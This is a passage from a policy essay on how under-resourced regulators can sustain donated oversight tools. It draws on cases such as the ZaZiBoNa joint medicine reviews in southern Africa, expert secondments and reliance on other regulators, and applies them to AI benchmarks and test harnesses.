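A regulator could similarly pay an outside evaluator for each AI test, but the evaluator would have less incentive to maintain the benchmark because it would keep earning fees after the benchmark went out of date. The contract would therefore have to pay separately for checking and updating the benchmark. The evaluator should also be independent of the developers whose models it tests.

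### Lending experts

Some authorities need expert help more than they need a product. In a scheme run by the World Economic Forum and the Cambridge SupTech Lab, companies lend experts to financial supervisors for short remote projects. Wellington and Resch, who work for those two organisations, describe two cases.

Staff at Abhi, a Pakistani financial technology company, designed a complaints system for a central bank in the Middle East. It turns complaints in Arabic or English, including handwritten ones, into structured records with summaries. All the components are open source and can run on the bank's own computers, so the bank would not depend on Abhi for a licence. In Mongolia, the software company Regnology examined how the Financial Regulatory Commission supervises firms. It found many manual steps, few checks on data quality and core tasks done in Excel. It then wrote a plan for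 introducing suptech.

Neither project had led to a working system when Wellington and Resch wrote about them. The central bank was exploring whether to put its system into use, and the Mongolian commission was preparing its first tool. Regnology's plan prioritized automated data reporting. The commission may well need that, but Regnology sells reporting technology, so a second opinion would be worthwhile.

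A secondment gives a supervisor skills it could not afford to hire, but only until the expert leaves. Cohen and Levinthal's point about tacit knowledge applies especially to short remote projects, because the expert has little chance to learn the office's routines. The regulator should retain more knowledge if it sends its own staff to work with experts. East African medicines regulators tried this by sending staff to joint review sessions with WHO in Copenhagen. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* (Sithole, Ngum and colleagues, 2024) reports that the regulators later moved the sessions to East Africa because the travel was unsustainable.

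### A legal duty to use the results

None of these arrangements gives officials a reason to act on what a tool finds. A law can do that by requiring them to use the tool's output in a decision they already have to make. In the Surat market, this kind of requirement made missing readings costly for the plants, which paid for most of the upkeep. Where the state runs the tool, a legal duty at least gives the regulator a stronger case for funding in the yearly budget.

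The duty has to fall on the right body. New York's law and India's national monitoring rules placed duties on companies, but the regulators did little with the resulting audits and readings.

A law can also keep a bad tool in use. If a legislature had written SWE-bench Verified into law in 2025, officials might still have to run it after its creator advised against using it. A safer law would require a current test of a particular ability and let a technical body, which would also need funding, choose and replace the test.

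### Joint medicine reviews in southern Africa

Regulators can also share the work. In 2013 the medicines regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started reviewing applications together. They called the scheme ZaZiBoNa, from the first two letters of each country's name. The word also means "look to the future" in Nyanja, a Zambian language. Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa*, describe how a review works:

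1. A manufacturer sends the same application to every country where it wants to sell the medicine, and pays each country's fee. It must apply to at least two active members.
2. A coordinator from Zimbabwe's regulator assigns one country to review the application and another to do a second review.
3. WHO checks the quality of their reports.
4. Assessors from the active members discuss the reports at a quarterly meeting and agree on a recommendation, usually after two rounds.
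5. Each country makes its own decision on whether to register the medicine.

All 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) now take part. Nine are active members, which means they can assess applications and inspect factories themselves. All nine answered a 2021 survey for Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa*, which gives these staff numbers:

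| Country | Assessors | Assessors who work on joint reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| DR Congo | 75 | 4 | 5% |
| Malawi | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Mozambique | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Namibia | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| South Africa | 33 | 12 | 36% |
| Tanzania | 59 | 20 | 34% |
| Zambia | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Zimbabwe | 20 | 20 | 100% |

Tanzania and Zimbabwe provide 40 of the 94 assessors. Five of the nine regulators named an unequal workload as a problem, and eight said they did not have enough staff for the joint reviews. Sharing reviews avoids duplicate work but does not increase the number of assessors. One regulator did not count joint reviews toward its official workload.

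All nine said that training through ZaZiBoNa had improved their assessors' performance. It may also have slowed the reviews. Sithole and colleagues report that some countries sent inexperienced assessors, and recommend separating training from the reviews so that only competent assessors do them. A country with eight or nine assessors would then lose some of the practice its staff need to become competent.

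### How fast the joint reviews are

The scheme aims for a median of nine months from the start of a joint review to a recommendation, including the time manufacturers take to answer questions. The median was five months in 2014, nine in each of the next three years, 18 in 2018 and nine in the first ten months of 2019. By the end of 2021 the overall median was 12 months, which suggests 2020 and 2021 were slow too.

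After that, each country still has to make its own decision. Medical Brief's *SADC harmonised medicines regulatory initiative a lesson for Africa* summarises an evaluation by Dube-Mwedzi and Suleman (2025) of seven regulators in the scheme's first five years. The national step took a median of five months, against a target of three. Together, the two steps took very roughly 17 months, against a target of 12. Some members' own procedures took over 650 days (about 21 months) in 2020, so a joint review could still save time in the slowest countries. But only two of the nine active regulators thought sharing the work sped up approval. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* reports an industry survey in which no company had received its joint report within the official time limit.

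By June 2022 the seven regulators had registered 152 of the 235 products assessed in those five years, or 65%. This rate is hard to judge because it is unclear whether all 235 had a positive recommendation. Only 56% of the joint reviews finished by October 2019 ended in one. If the 235 include products that were rejected or withdrawn, the regulators followed nearly all the positive recommendations. If all 235 were recommended, about a third were not registered in any of the seven countries. Some manufacturers may also have decided not to enter a market. *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* reports that many did so in the neighbouring scheme, where no jointly reviewed product had been registered in more than five countries.

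Joint reviews remain a small part of national work. They accounted for 11% of Zimbabwe's registrations in 2017 and 2019 and 4% in 2018, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*, even though Zimbabwe coordinates the joint review scheme, ZaZiBoNa. The pace of joint reviews also seems to have slowed. ZaZiBoNa had assessed 333 applications by December 2021, about 41 a year. SADC (2024) puts the total at "over 350" in October 2023, after ten years. If that means fewer than 400, the later rate was at most 36 a year and perhaps only ten.

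### Who pays for ZaZiBoNa

The scheme is cheap. Dube-Mwedzi and Suleman put the cost at $2,768 per joint recommendation. If that applies to all 235 products, the total was about $650,000 over five years. That is less than $19,000 a year for each of the seven regulators, which is probably less than one analyst would cost.

ZaZiBoNa's members take turns hosting its quarterly meetings, and the host pays the expenses. Manufacturers pay for factory inspections. Outside money has come from the UK, WHO, the Gates Foundation, an African Union agency and the World Bank, which funded the wider SADC project from 2018 to 2020. Sithole and colleagues wrote in 2020 that members' own contributions and the scheme's frugality would keep it going without donors. Two of the paper's four authors, Sithole and Mahlangu, worked for the Zimbabwean regulator that coordinates the scheme, so they knew it well but were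 hardly neutral.

Nobody has tested their claim, because new donors have kept arriving. SADC credits a programme funded by the European Union and Germany with making the tenth anniversary possible. The members could perhaps afford the meetings themselves, but it is less clear who would pay for the training and WHO's quality checks.

A fee earmarked for joint reviews would provide steadier income. The West African scheme already charges manufacturers a regional fee on top of national fees, and the southern and East African schemes plan to pilot a regional fee. None of the three has a binding legal framework, so each depends on national regulators to carry out its recommendations. The EU's planned testing support for AI has a firmer legal basis, but national authorities would still have to act on the results.

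Pooling may also suit medicines better than AI models. The members review the same application, and a pill normally stays the same after approval. A shared AI test would need far more frequent updates, and a developer could easily replace its model before a 12-month review ended.

### Relying on another regulator

A regulator that cannot contribute to a pool can still use another regulator's work. Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues (2025) report in *The Economic Impact of Reliance on an African Medicines Regulatory Authority* that South Africa cleared a backlog of 16,000 medicine applications partly in this way. Eswatini, Mauritius and Namibia recognise South Africa's decisions, and Zanzibar recognises Tanzania's.

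Relying on another regulator's decision takes much less staff time than running a tool, but someone still has to judge whether the decision fits local conditions. It also moves the upkeep problem to the body that does the testing. For example, WHO's prequalification programme checks medicines and vaccines so that other organisations don't have to. The Center for Global Development explains that WHO created it in 1987 to guide UNICEF's vaccine purchases and extended it to medicines in 2001 in response to HIV/AIDS. Small regulators therefore came to rely on a programme built around donors' purchases, and they could lose a lot if donors buy less.

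### What counts as continuing

Gibson, Andersson and colleagues, who had earlier studied Sida, write in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* that only a few aid programmes outlast donor support and that even fewer seem to bring lasting improvements. How many outlast it depends heavily on what counts as continuing.

If a programme has five parts, such as software, training, a help desk, yearly updates and a budget line, and each has an independent 50% chance of surviving, at least one part will survive in 97% of programmes ($1-0.5^5$) and all five in only 3%. Two reviewers of the same programmes could therefore report almost complete success or almost complete failure, depending on whether they require one part to survive or all five. The parts probably tend to survive or fail together, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

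Ostrom and colleagues advised Sida to state, for each project, what should last, for how long, how the aid would help, and how to measure the result. They define sustainability as how long the benefits last, so paying for a tool is not enough. The US count of radiation detectors that partner countries "sustain" would not meet that standard.

ZaZiBoNa's regulators clearly still meet, and the programme has done fairly well at getting countries to register the medicines it reviews. It is still unknown whether it could continue without donors. A programme can also end without failing, as when a regulator replaces a donated benchmark with a better one and continues its oversight.

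### When to refuse a tool

A regulator should probably refuse a tool unless it can name the person who will run the tool, the decision the results will inform, and the organisation that will keep the tool up to date. Officials may promise to settle these questions later, but the donor has the most reason to help before the handover.

The less likely staff are to use a tool, the more valuable it also has to be when they do. If upkeep costs $C$ a year and staff will use the results with probability $q$, the yearly benefit from use has to exceed $C/q$. For the first section's hypothetical regulator, a harness costs $120,000 a year. If the chance of use is 40%, the benefit has to exceed $300,000, which equals the regulator's entire technical budget. For a checklist that costs $5,000 a year and has an 80% chance of use, the benefit only has to exceed $6,250.

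Refusing a donation is harder than this arithmetic suggests. The National Academy of Medicine notes that recipients may hide their real opinion of a donation for fear of damaging the relationship or losing future gifts. An agency head may also like to announce a partnership with a famous AI company. Unwanted gifts can also be expensive to get rid of. After the 2010 earthquake, one Haitian hospital had no money to spare for disposing of donated equipment it could not use, so it filled a large storage room with it.

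Regulators may find it easier to agree on sensible terms for a loan than for a gift. Loaned machines did best in the three-country hospital survey, though the hospitals that received them may have differed in other ways. A regulator could borrow a test harness for six months, agree in advance on how many official cases staff should use it in, and return or delete it if they fall short. It could instead ask the donor to pay for an analyst or for finished test reports.

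A tool for investigating rare accidents may be worth having even if it sits idle for years, as long as somebody checks it regularly and practises with it.
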